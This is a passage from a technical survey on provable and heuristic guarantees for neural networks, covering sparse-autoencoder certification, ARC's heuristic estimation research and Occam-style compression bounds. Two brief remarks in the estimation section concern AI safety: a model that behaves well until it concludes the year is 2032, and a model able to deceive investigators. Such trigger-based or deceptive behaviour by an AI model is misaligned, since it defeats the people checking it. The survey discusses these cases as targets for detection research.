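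These guarantees compare final outputs, so they apply to the whole network without anyone having to combine results from separate layers. They don't show that the network is right, since a faithful circuit reproduces its mistakes. The full network is trivially a faithful circuit of itself, so a certificate is informative only if the circuit is small. Removing parts one at a time can miss a small circuit, because two parts may cancel each other, so that removing either one breaks the agreement but removing both preserves it. Hadad and colleagues prove that their algorithm avoids this problem when the circuit has both guarantees, the region for the outside values includes the region for the inputs, and the outside values can be combined freely.

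### Replacement networks in language models

Verifiers can handle pieces of a language model, but not yet a full one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined the small networks that researchers use to interpret the layers of larger ones. A sparse autoencoder works like a crosscoder for a single layer, rewriting the residual stream as a sum of a few features. A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to imitate one layer's MLP. People who read features off such a replacement network assume that it matches the model.

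Ladner and Althoff tested how closely the replacement matches the model on GPT-2 and four newer open-weight models with 1 to 3 billion weights. They took sentences from Wikipedia, rephrased each one in several ways, and recorded the model's activations at a chosen word. For each sentence and layer, they computed the smallest box containing all the recorded activations. The verifier then searched for the smallest $\delta$ for which it could prove that, everywhere in the box, no coordinate of the replacement's output differs from the model's by more than $\delta$. The median time was 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

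For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified difference is typically below 1. But Ladner and Althoff observed changes of about that size in the model's residual stream under such inputs, so the certificate doesn't show that the autoencoder follows those changes. In later layers the certified difference is much larger. A direct search for bad points also found larger differences there, so the verifier's weakness isn't the only cause. Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of the objective cut the certified difference by about 90%, to a median of about 50. That certificate is still vacuous compared with a predictor that always returns the centre of the box, which would have a far better guarantee because the boxes in that layer typically extend only 0.7 from their centre in any coordinate.

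The same calculation can show that a feature stays among the 20 strongest throughout the box. The feature passes if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. For the layer-6 autoencoder of GPT-2, only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 pass. The true number may be higher, because the test assumes every other feature can reach its maximum at once, even if no single point in the box allows that. But searches of the boxes also found considerable instability. With a single word replaced by a synonym, they found points for GPT-2's least stable layer where only 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained on average. Some change is expected, since GPT-2's next-word prediction changes for 21% of these small rephrasings.

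The meaning of the results for actual text is less clear. Every point in a small box around a photograph is a possible photograph, but most points in a box of activations may not correspond to any sentence. The paper's leading example replaces "someone" with "somebody" in a request about culturing a sample, and features related to biology disappear from the top of the list. They disappear at a point that a search found inside the box, and nobody has shown that any sentence produces those activations. One can measure the difference for recorded rephrasings directly, without a proof. The guarantee covers an unrecorded rephrasing only if its activations fall inside the box.

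### From one layer to the whole model

The results for separate layers don't yet combine into a guarantee for a whole language model. To combine them, the verifier would have to show that every output a layer can produce from inputs in its box lies inside the next layer's box, all the way through the model. Ladner and Althoff drew each box from recorded activations, so this containment isn't guaranteed. They estimate that the box for layer 6 of GPT-2 would need to be about five times as wide.

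Their experiments with boxes of fixed size show how expensive that would be. The table gives the median certified difference for the layer-6 autoencoder.

| Distance from the centre to the edge of the box | Standard autoencoder | Retrained with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,100 |

Widening the box fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raises the certified difference 160-fold for the standard autoencoder and 190-fold for the retrained one. A wider box also allows a wider range of outputs, so the next layer's box must be wider too, and the worst case grows from layer to layer, as in the opening calculation.

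Ladner and Althoff propose giving the verifier more time, enlarging boxes where the bounds allow it, and retraining the language model so that its layers stretch their inputs less. Retraining addresses the cause most directly because it lowers $K$. But the guarantee would cover only the retrained model, and its developers would have to check how much of the original's ability it had lost.

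## Estimates from weights in place of proofs

Worst-case errors make proofs about deep networks very loose, so ARC proposes replacing the proof with a heuristic estimate, a best guess deduced from the network's weights. The true value can be above or below the estimate, and the estimate changes when someone points out structure it did not account for.

### Assuming no structure by default

As far as anyone has counted, about one in ten decimal digits of π is a 0. Proving that this continues forever is extremely hard, because the proof would have to rule out every pattern that might favour some digits over others further on. But with no known pattern, we can easily guess the proportion by treating each digit as a random draw from ten possibilities, which gives one in ten. If somebody found a pattern, we would change the guess. ARC uses the term "presumption of independence" for this default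 of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone shows a connection.

ARC argues that proofs about large networks run into the same difficulty. Suppose one neuron in an image classifier detects curves and passes its signal to another curve detector in a later layer. A proof that the second neuron responds to curves would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers who study such circuits normally assume there is no cancelling neuron unless they find one. ARC wants to turn this habit into a method of calculation.

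ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of an estimate that needs revising. Take the formula ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) AND ($x_2$ AND $x_3$), where each input is true half the time. Treating its four terms as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that the formula is true, and nothing in the calculation shows that this is wrong. But $x_2$ appears twice, so only three inputs have to be true, and the correct probability is 1/8.

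ARC has also tried the approach on the max-of-four network. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of taking their worst values. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds, which average 95.3% for the cubic proof. The comparison isn't exact, because Wu estimates the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, and only for sequences without repeated numbers. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, that leaves out about 9% of sequences.

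### Surprise accounting

Without a proof, people need another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC's first proposal was surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. It adds two quantities, both in bits. The first counts the choices and coincidences that the explanation takes as given, and corresponds to the length of a proof. The second is the surprise that remains, $\log_2(1/p)$ for behaviour that has probability $p$ under the explanation, and corresponds to the tightness of the proof's bound.

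ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for every input.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
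| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Eight inputs have $2^8=256$ possible settings. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four pairs of inputs, which reduces the surprise to $\log_2(4/3)=0.415$ bits per setting. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit.

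The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each half has 15 connections that can carry a NOT. Exactly one of the halves has a NOT at each of the eight inputs, while at the other seven connections either both have one or neither does. This makes the halves slightly more likely to give opposite answers, which raises the estimated probability of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. The pattern takes 15 bits to specify and saves 15.08, so by itself it gives a net saving of only 0.08 bits.

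In the last pattern, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Together with the NOT gates, this means the second half always gives the opposite answer to the first. One of the two answers is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. Matching the seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits and leaves no surprise.

To judge whether a better explanation might exist, ARC compares the total surprise with the number of design choices behind the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the first half at random, then fixed seven gates and 15 NOT positions in the second half, as well as the final OR, to force the output to be TRUE. That makes 23 binary choices, the same as the total surprise, so there's no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

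The best explanation here is also a proof, but the 107.25-bit explanation isn't. For some circuits, no proof would be practical. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, ARC would expect the best explanation to treat the output as random.

ARC no longer uses surprise as its main test. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, explained in a talk (Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*) that it was never clear why a useful explanation had to meet this requirement. ARC now asks whether an explanation helps predict a network's behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs.

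### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on $N$ random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is the variance of a single output divided by $N$. ARC conjectures that a calculation based on the network's structure can always do as well. To state this, write $\varepsilon^2=1/N$, and let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input that consists of two parts, $c$ and $x$. According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$, at most about as long as the weights, such that:

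1. $G$ takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is no worse than that of sampling, on average over $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

3. $G$ is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure.

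Without the input $c$, called the context, the explanation could simply be the average output, written down in advance, and $G$ could copy it. Instead, the explanation must be fixed before a context is drawn at random, and $G$ must then estimate the average over $x$ in that context. If the context has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ possible contexts, and a list of their averages would be far longer than the weights. The explanation therefore has to contain information that helps $G$ estimate the average in most contexts.

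ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because a single context could contain any computer program, and an explanation written beforehand couldn't help with every program.

The third condition rules out ordinary sampling. Suppose the structure known so far suggests that a network's average output is 0, and someone runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator has to give $100/2^n$, because the runs establish the output for only those 100 inputs, and the known structure gives no reason to expect the same output for the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can give 1.

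ARC believes the principle because any large departure from a naive guess must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 for 49% of inputs, although a naive calculation gives 50%. The cause could be that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, 49% of their 1,024 settings give a 1. Identifying those ten bits is then enough of an explanation, and the estimator can check the 1,024 settings directly. If it has time to check only 512 of them, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its expected squared error is then about a quarter of that from 512 random samples, which is a modest improvement. ARC therefore conjectures only that estimators can match sampling in general.

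For networks with a lot of structure, ARC hopes to do much better than sampling. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the disaster by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the estimates.

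ARC expects the explanation to be a mathematical object that an algorithm will use and that may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Sampling is weakest at estimating rare failures, which can become common when the inputs change. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several alternatives to sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and common Spanish tokens, with each token drawn independently. For each distribution, they picked up to 256 target tokens and estimated the probability that the model would rank each one first as the next token. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,536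 runs, so plain sampling would almost never produce the target.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution $Q$ that makes the target more common, then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

If $Q$ makes an input 1,000 times more common than it is under $D$, a hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. One version adjusts each token's probability separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, swapping one token at a time.

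Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, relies on the presumption of independence. It records the model's last internal activations on 65,536 random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction important for the target token. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The simplest alternative fits a normal distribution to the difference between the target token's score and the highest score.

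Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by $r-\ln r-1$, where $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate four times too low scores about 1.6, and so does one about twelve times too high. The table gives the average scores, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
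| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The independence-based method beats plain sampling, though by less in the deeper models, and importance sampling beats both. With many more runs, the independence-based method improved but levelled off while still worse than importance sampling, so its main problem is that the two parts aren't independent. It also falls short of ARC's ideal because it starts from samples and uses only the last layer's activations.

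ARC still prefers this direction because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the 256 output bits as random. Hilton also gives an example closer to a safety problem, in which a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to fake a convincing 2032, but analysing the weights might still reveal the part of the model that checks the date.

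The ranking in the table also depends on how the methods are scored. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in real use, and they repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which is the worst mistake to make about a dangerous event. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

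Parulekar and Liu also propose their own method, which splits a rare event into less rare steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, this method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better, because its errors are mostly overestimates. That tendency comes from a false assumption, so it may not carry over to other models. The new method makes an independence assumption too, and some of its estimates for hexadecimal strings were far too low.

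### Wide networks with random weights

ARC then turned to simpler networks, where it has beaten sampling with a method that doesn't run the network on any inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons with $n$ neurons in each hidden layer. They draw all the weights at random, keep them fixed, and estimate that particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

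Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a description of the whole input distribution through the network. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The inputs are normally distributed, so their higher-order cumulants are all zero and the full set is known exactly. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way, but a ReLU requires an approximation. For example, if a neuron's input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. The algorithm repeats these steps for each layer to estimate the network's average output.

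The algorithm saves work by ignoring cumulants above some order $K$. In a wide network with random weights, any two neurons in a layer are almost uncorrelated, so the ignored terms are small and the squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows. Terms that involve the same neuron more than once are not small, so the algorithm handles them separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this step, the error stopped shrinking with width.

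Sampling needs about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations for a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and an $\varepsilon$ of at most about $1/n$. It concerns the average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any one network.

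Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 gave similar results, as long as the networks were not too deep. With two hidden layers, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same number of operations. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The comparison counts operations instead of time, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the current code is often slower than sampling in practice.

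The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks with four hidden layers so that the average output was the probability that a certain value exceeds 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and its typical error was less than 30% of the true probability even when that probability was about one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was close to one in 57 million.

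None of this extends to trained networks yet. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, which the algorithm would ignore. Wu and colleagues may have seen this effect when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the network was no longer random once training had begun. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, still missing, would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each training step to account for new structure.

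Even very small trained networks are still difficult. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 weights, ARC fully understands the smallest model it has studied but not the largest. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

### When an estimate is worth having

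The first test of a bound is whether it beats a trivial value. That test doesn't work for an estimate, which can be plausible and still wrong. For example, anyone can estimate a ten-class classifier's accuracy at 10% without looking at it. The matching sampling principle suggests that an estimate is worth having if it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute. ARC has met this standard for wide random networks with few layers, at least when compute is measured in operations. For small transformers, its independence-based method beats plain sampling but not importance sampling, which is the stronger competitor.

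The standard also depends on the measure of error. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion and the compute budget allows 100,000 runs. Sampling has an expected squared error of about $10^{-14}$. Always answering zero has a squared error of $10^{-18}$, which is 10,000 times smaller, and requires no knowledge of the network. The matching sampling principle partly avoids this problem by requiring good estimates at every budget, since with enough runs sampling becomes more accurate than answering zero. At a fixed budget, a measure based on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability is better.

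### Objections and ARC's answers

A heuristic estimate can be wrong without warning. If 100,000 independent trials produce no failure, the held-out bound limits the failure rate to 0.003% at 95% confidence. A heuristic estimate of one in a billion is much lower, but it does not limit the true rate. One overlooked connection, like the repeated $x_2$ in the small formula, can make the estimate far too low.

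ARC answers that people can come to trust an estimate by searching thoroughly for structure. It also proposes a version of the matching sampling principle in which a second algorithm monitors the training run and builds the explanation as the network learns. If this worked, the estimates would be provably accurate on average over training runs. That would be a real guarantee, but the estimate for a particular model could still be inaccurate.

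The estimator would also have to rely on the explanation without checking it. ARC accepts this because some facts about a network have no short proof. For instance, training might have tried many settings of the weights and kept one that behaves oddly by chance. The second algorithm could detect this during training and report it, but couldn't give a short proof of it. Allowing time to check the explanation would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which is about 8,300 even for the max-of-four network. ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice.

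The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition either, although the principle depends on it. Without the third condition, sampling would satisfy the principle trivially. Hilton says that ARC's researchers can confidently classify most algorithms by asking whether the algorithm ever generalises from examples without identifying a reason, but he concedes that outsiders can't yet apply the definition. This is a serious problem for the general conjecture but a smaller one for any single algorithm, because anyone can compare its errors with those of sampling.

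The most serious doubt is whether anyone can find the explanations. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians can usually explain by hand the surprising patterns they discover by hand, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can likewise find explanations for the far more complex behaviour it discovers in training. Christiano puts the chance that this second bet succeeds at "less than 50-50", and the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

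One commenter on Christiano's post compared the plan to a bet that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but has little to do with whether P = NP. Part of the reason may be that the second algorithm would follow the training that put hidden structure into the network, rather than search for that structure in the finished network. ARC would allow the algorithm to use as much compute as the training itself.

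Even a perfect estimate would need a formal definition of the event, as a deductive bound does. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model's output, for example by counting code as faulty if a second model classifies it as buggy. The second model's mistakes would then carry over into the estimate. Christiano would ask how likely people would be to find something badly wrong if they investigated. That question has a definite answer, but a model that could deceive the investigators would still get a low estimate.

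## Whether compression connects the two kinds of guarantee

An Occam bound is tight when a model has a short code, and a compact proof is useful because it is short. Researchers who study how networks work also prefer short explanations. But each method measures length differently, so a network can be simple by one measure and complex by another. Understanding a network better therefore does not necessarily tighten the statistical guarantee on it.

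### What each method keeps short

| | Occam bound | Compact proof | Surprise accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be short | Code for a model chosen after seeing the data | Calculation that checks a claim about fixed weights | List of choices and coincidences that an explanation takes as given |
| Unit | Bits | Operations | Bits |
| Misfit | Errors on the training sample | Accuracy that the proof fails to establish | Surprise that remains |
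| How length and misfit combine | By a formula that depends on the sample size | No fixed rule | By addition |
| What it needs | Independent examples and a code fixed beforehand | An explicit input distribution | A default assumption of no structure |
| Result | Ceiling on error, with failure probability $\delta$ | Floor on accuracy, with no failure probability | Score for the explanation, with no guarantee |

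An Occam bound includes a penalty for choosing the model after seeing the data. If someone fixes a network with a trillion random weights before drawing the sample, no penalty is needed, and an ordinary held-out bound applies. A compact proof takes the weights as given, so it doesn't matter how anyone chose them. But the proof requires working out what the weights do, which would take an enormous amount of computation for a trillion weights.

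The methods also differ in how they weigh length against misfit. Surprise accounting adds the two. In an Occam bound with no training errors, each extra bit of code raises the upper bound on the error rate by about $\ln 2/n$. Compact proofs have no rule for how many extra operations a percentage point of accuracy justifies.

### The case for a link

All three methods trade off complexity against fit. ARC compares surprise accounting to the Bayesian information criterion, a formula for choosing between statistical models. The formula adds a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of how badly the model fits. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs similarly, treating better understanding as stronger compression, which usually loses some detail.

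Occam-type bounds and compact proofs share more than this trade-off, because both improve when parts of a network hardly affect its answers. In a PAC-Bayes bound, a weight that can keep its prior distribution adds nothing to the KL term. In a compact proof, the program can skip a part if even its worst possible value leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who finds that some part of a network doesn't matter could use that finding to improve both. This is still an analogy, since a PAC-Bayes bound only requires the network to tolerate typical changes, while a proof requires it to tolerate the worst ones.

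An explanation could also shorten the code directly. If a network follows a simple rule, we can write down the rule and the few numbers it doesn't specify, instead of all the weights. A shorter code always lowers an Occam bound if the training error stays the same. With 384,000 examples and no training errors, saving 10,000 bits lowers the bound by up to 1.8 percentage points. This part of the argument is proved, provided that the language for writing explanations doesn't depend on the sample and that a decoder can rebuild the model from its explanation. Most published explanations fail the second condition, because they describe only part of what a network does.

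### An Occam bound for the max-of-four network

The next table gives Occam bounds for the max-of-four networks of Gross and colleagues. They did not compute such a bound, so the figures are a new calculation from the details they give. Each network has 8,320 weights and was trained on 384,000 random sequences in a single pass. The average training error is 0.08%, and the confidence level is 95%.

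| Bits per weight | Code length | Examples for a 5-point penalty (square-root form) | Examples for a 5% error ceiling (KL form) | Accuracy guaranteed by the 384,000 examples (KL form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 266,240 bits | 37 million | 3.9 million | 61% |
| 4 | 33,280 bits | 4.6 million | 0.49 million | 94% |

At 32 bits per weight, the square-root formula requires 37 million examples, more than twice the 16.8 million sequences that exist. Running the network on every sequence would take less work and give the network's exact accuracy. But much of the 37 million is due to the choice of formula, since the KL form requires only 3.9 million examples.

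At 4 bits per weight, the Occam bound from the training sample is 94%, almost as high as the 95.3% that the cubic proof gives without any sample. This assumes that the network stays as accurate when each weight is rounded to one of 16 levels, which is untested. Even then, the closeness of the two figures would be a coincidence. Doubling the training sample would raise the Occam bound to about 97% without changing the proved accuracy. Any other network with 8,320 four-bit weights and the same training error would also get 94%, whatever its mechanism. Computing the Occam bound requires running the trained network on its training sequences, which takes about 10 billion operations, nearly 300 times as many as the cubic proof.

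Knowing the mechanism can shorten the code far more than rounding does. A decoder could build an idealised network in which attention scores rise by the same step from each number to the next, and each answer's score is the total attention on that number. Only the step needs coding, which takes 32 bits. With the measured step, the largest number gets 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it, so even three copies of the lower number can't outweigh it. The idealised network is therefore right on every sequence, and the same 384,000 examples bound its error below 0.01%.

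This excellent guarantee applies to the idealised network, not the trained one. Extending it to the trained network requires a limit on how often the two disagree. Since the idealised network is always right, they disagree exactly when the trained network is wrong. Measuring their disagreement is therefore the same as testing the trained network, so the explanation adds nothing to the certificate.

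The code must also be independent of the training sample. Gross and colleagues found the mechanism by studying a trained network, so a code based on that mechanism depends on that network's sample. The code would still be valid for the other 150 networks if each trained on its own random sequences. Another solution is to write the idealised network as a program in an existing programming language. If the program took 1,000 bits, the ceiling on its error would be 0.18%.

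Unexplained dimensionality can't serve as the code length that an Occam bound requires. It counts real numbers, but not the bits needed to encode each one. The cubic proof leaves 12,800 of these numbers, more than the network has weights, and coding them at 32 bits each would lower the guaranteed accuracy from 61% to 47%. The proofs with a low-rank attention table leave only about 4,096, but those describe a simplified network, so a decoder could not rebuild the trained one from them.

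### Short codes without short proofs

A pseudorandom function is a short program whose outputs look random to anyone who lacks its key. Suppose one has a 256-bit key and turns each input into a single bit, and we want to estimate the share of inputs for which that bit is 1. By an Occam bound, the share of 1s in a sample of a million random inputs is within about one percentage point of the true share. This holds even if someone picked the key after seeing the sample, because the key is only 256 bits long.

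For many such functions, however, nobody knows a short proof that the true share is close to half. ARC lists the behaviour of certain cryptographic hash functions among the things that seem to result from a lack of structure but that people consider out of reach of proof. A block cipher is an easier case, because it never turns two different 128-bit blocks into the same 128-bit output. Every possible output therefore occurs exactly once, so the first output bit is 1 for exactly half of all inputs. Without a regularity like this, the only known proof may be to try every input. So as far as anyone knows, a short code doesn't generally come with a short proof.

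This matters in practice because some of the best compression methods rely on pseudorandom numbers. For example, the 374-byte code for a handwritten-digit classifier left out everything the agreed random seed generated. Most of this material would look like noise to someone trying to prove a bound from the finished weights, and a proof has to assume the worst case for noise.

A requential code provides even less information about a mechanism. Decoding it produces an ordinary network with no explanation of how it works, so anyone who wants to understand the network would still have to study its weights.

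Making a network larger could shorten its code, and so improve its Occam bound, while making a compact proof harder. Qiu and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, larger ones had much shorter requential codes, as did larger ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. But a proof based on the weights must account for more parameters in a larger model and for every member of an ensemble.

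A short proof doesn't require a short code either, because the property being proved can be much simpler than the network. Suppose a task counts any even number as a right answer, and a network's output layer can produce only even numbers. The structure of that layer is enough to prove that the network is always right. But the choice of even number for each input may be so irregular that describing the network takes millions of bits.

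### Description length as a test of explanations

Minimum description length is a principle for choosing between statistical models. It favours the model that gives the shortest total message when one writes down the model and then the data with the model's help. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply it to explanations of networks. The network's behaviour takes the place of the data, and the explanation takes the place of the model:

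$$L(\text{behaviour})=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{explanation}).$$

The first term measures how complex the explanation is, and the second measures how unfaithful it is, as the number of bits needed to correct it until it matches the network. Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum standard of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that meets it, rather than minimising the sum of the two terms. They do this because researchers can calculate a network's behaviour exactly, whereas ordinary data contain noise.

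They estimate complexity by rewriting the network as a diagram of connected parts. For example, a classifier that names both an animal and its colour may mix the two calculations. Separating them makes each part simpler but adds connections to the diagram. The total also includes the bits needed to relate the parts to ideas that people understand. Rewriting a network in a shorter form improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as any increase in the bits needed for this interpretation.

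Gauderis and colleagues prove that every shorter rewriting passes this test if the code gives shorter strings to networks that are easier to interpret. But this condition assumes most of what we would want to show, since such a code already ranks networks by how well people can understand them. They acknowledge this and say that their results don't depend on whether important behaviour is understandable to humans.

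Their theory involves no data sample and no true risk, so it doesn't bound a network's error on new inputs. Its description length could be used in an Occam bound if, as with any explanation, the language doesn't depend on the sample and a decoder can rebuild the model. The bound would leave out the interpretation cost, because a decoder doesn't need to understand what it rebuilds. A network made of a few incomprehensible parts would get the same bound as an equally accurate one made of familiar parts, if both took the same number of bits to describe.

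Gauderis and colleagues also acknowledge that standard description length assumes an interpreter with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human. Under that assumption, a pseudorandom function counts as simple. They point to "epiplexity", a measure of structure for observers with limited computing power, as a possible replacement. Epiplexity would be closer to proof length, which depends on the amount of computation.

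*Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three other ways to measure simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. Sparse autoencoders normally keep the number of active features small, which favours enormous dictionaries of narrow features because a narrow feature counts the same as a broad one. Counting bits removes some of this advantage, since picking one feature takes 20 bits in a dictionary of a million but 10 bits in a dictionary of a thousand. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that switching to description length helped avoid unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size. The paper still calls the right measure of simplicity an open question.

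### Compressing weights and compressing representations

Learning theorists also use "compression" for what happens inside a network. According to the information bottleneck, a theory of representation learning, a good network keeps the information in the input that helps predict the answer and discards the rest. The usual measure is the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, the number of bits of information that the internal representation $Z$ contains about the input $X$. The encoder is the part of the network that turns $X$ into $Z$.

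The original theory treats the encoder as fixed, although training chooses it using the data. An encoder can then memorise the training examples and still appear to discard information. Yang, Shi and colleagues show how the missing term relates to the length of a code for the weights. Write $X$ for all the training inputs together, $Z$ for their representations, $\phi$ for the encoder and $\theta$ for its weights. Then

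$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Z\mid\phi)+I(X;\phi),\qquad I(X;\phi)\le H(\theta)\le\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)].$$

The first term on the right is the information the representations provide once the encoder is known, and the second is the information the encoder itself carries about the training inputs. $H(\theta)$ is the entropy of the weights and $L(\theta)$ is their code length in bits, for weights stored with finite precision. An encoder can't carry more information about the data than it takes to write its weights down, so a short code for the weights limits the second term.

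This result is proved in only one direction. If training ignored the data and picked all the weights at random, the encoder would reveal nothing about the training inputs, yet writing it down could take millions of bits. The result also doesn't constrain the first term. Yang, Shi and colleagues conclude that a model with a short code is also compressive in the modern information-bottleneck sense. That conclusion goes further than the inequality, because an encoder that copies its input unchanged has a very short code and discards nothing. Mutual information also doesn't depend on how the encoder does its calculation, so the result connects two kinds of compression without connecting either to a mechanism.

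### Certifying a language model through its features

A more direct bridge is to use an interpretable model as the surrogate in a disagreement bound. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, tried this on three language models. At one layer, they replaced the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run as usual. They also restricted the surrogate to a pool of features that had appeared in a separate calibration text. The original model's risk is then at most

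$$R(\text{surrogate})+\text{(average change in loss from the reconstruction)}+\Delta\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the width of the range of the smoothed loss. They estimated all three terms on held-out text. A further version adds an Occam penalty for the choice of pool. The table gives the upper bounds in bits per token.

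| Model | Direct held-out bound | Bound through the surrogate | Same, with the Occam penalty | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.6 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.3 | 8.3 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 8.2 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

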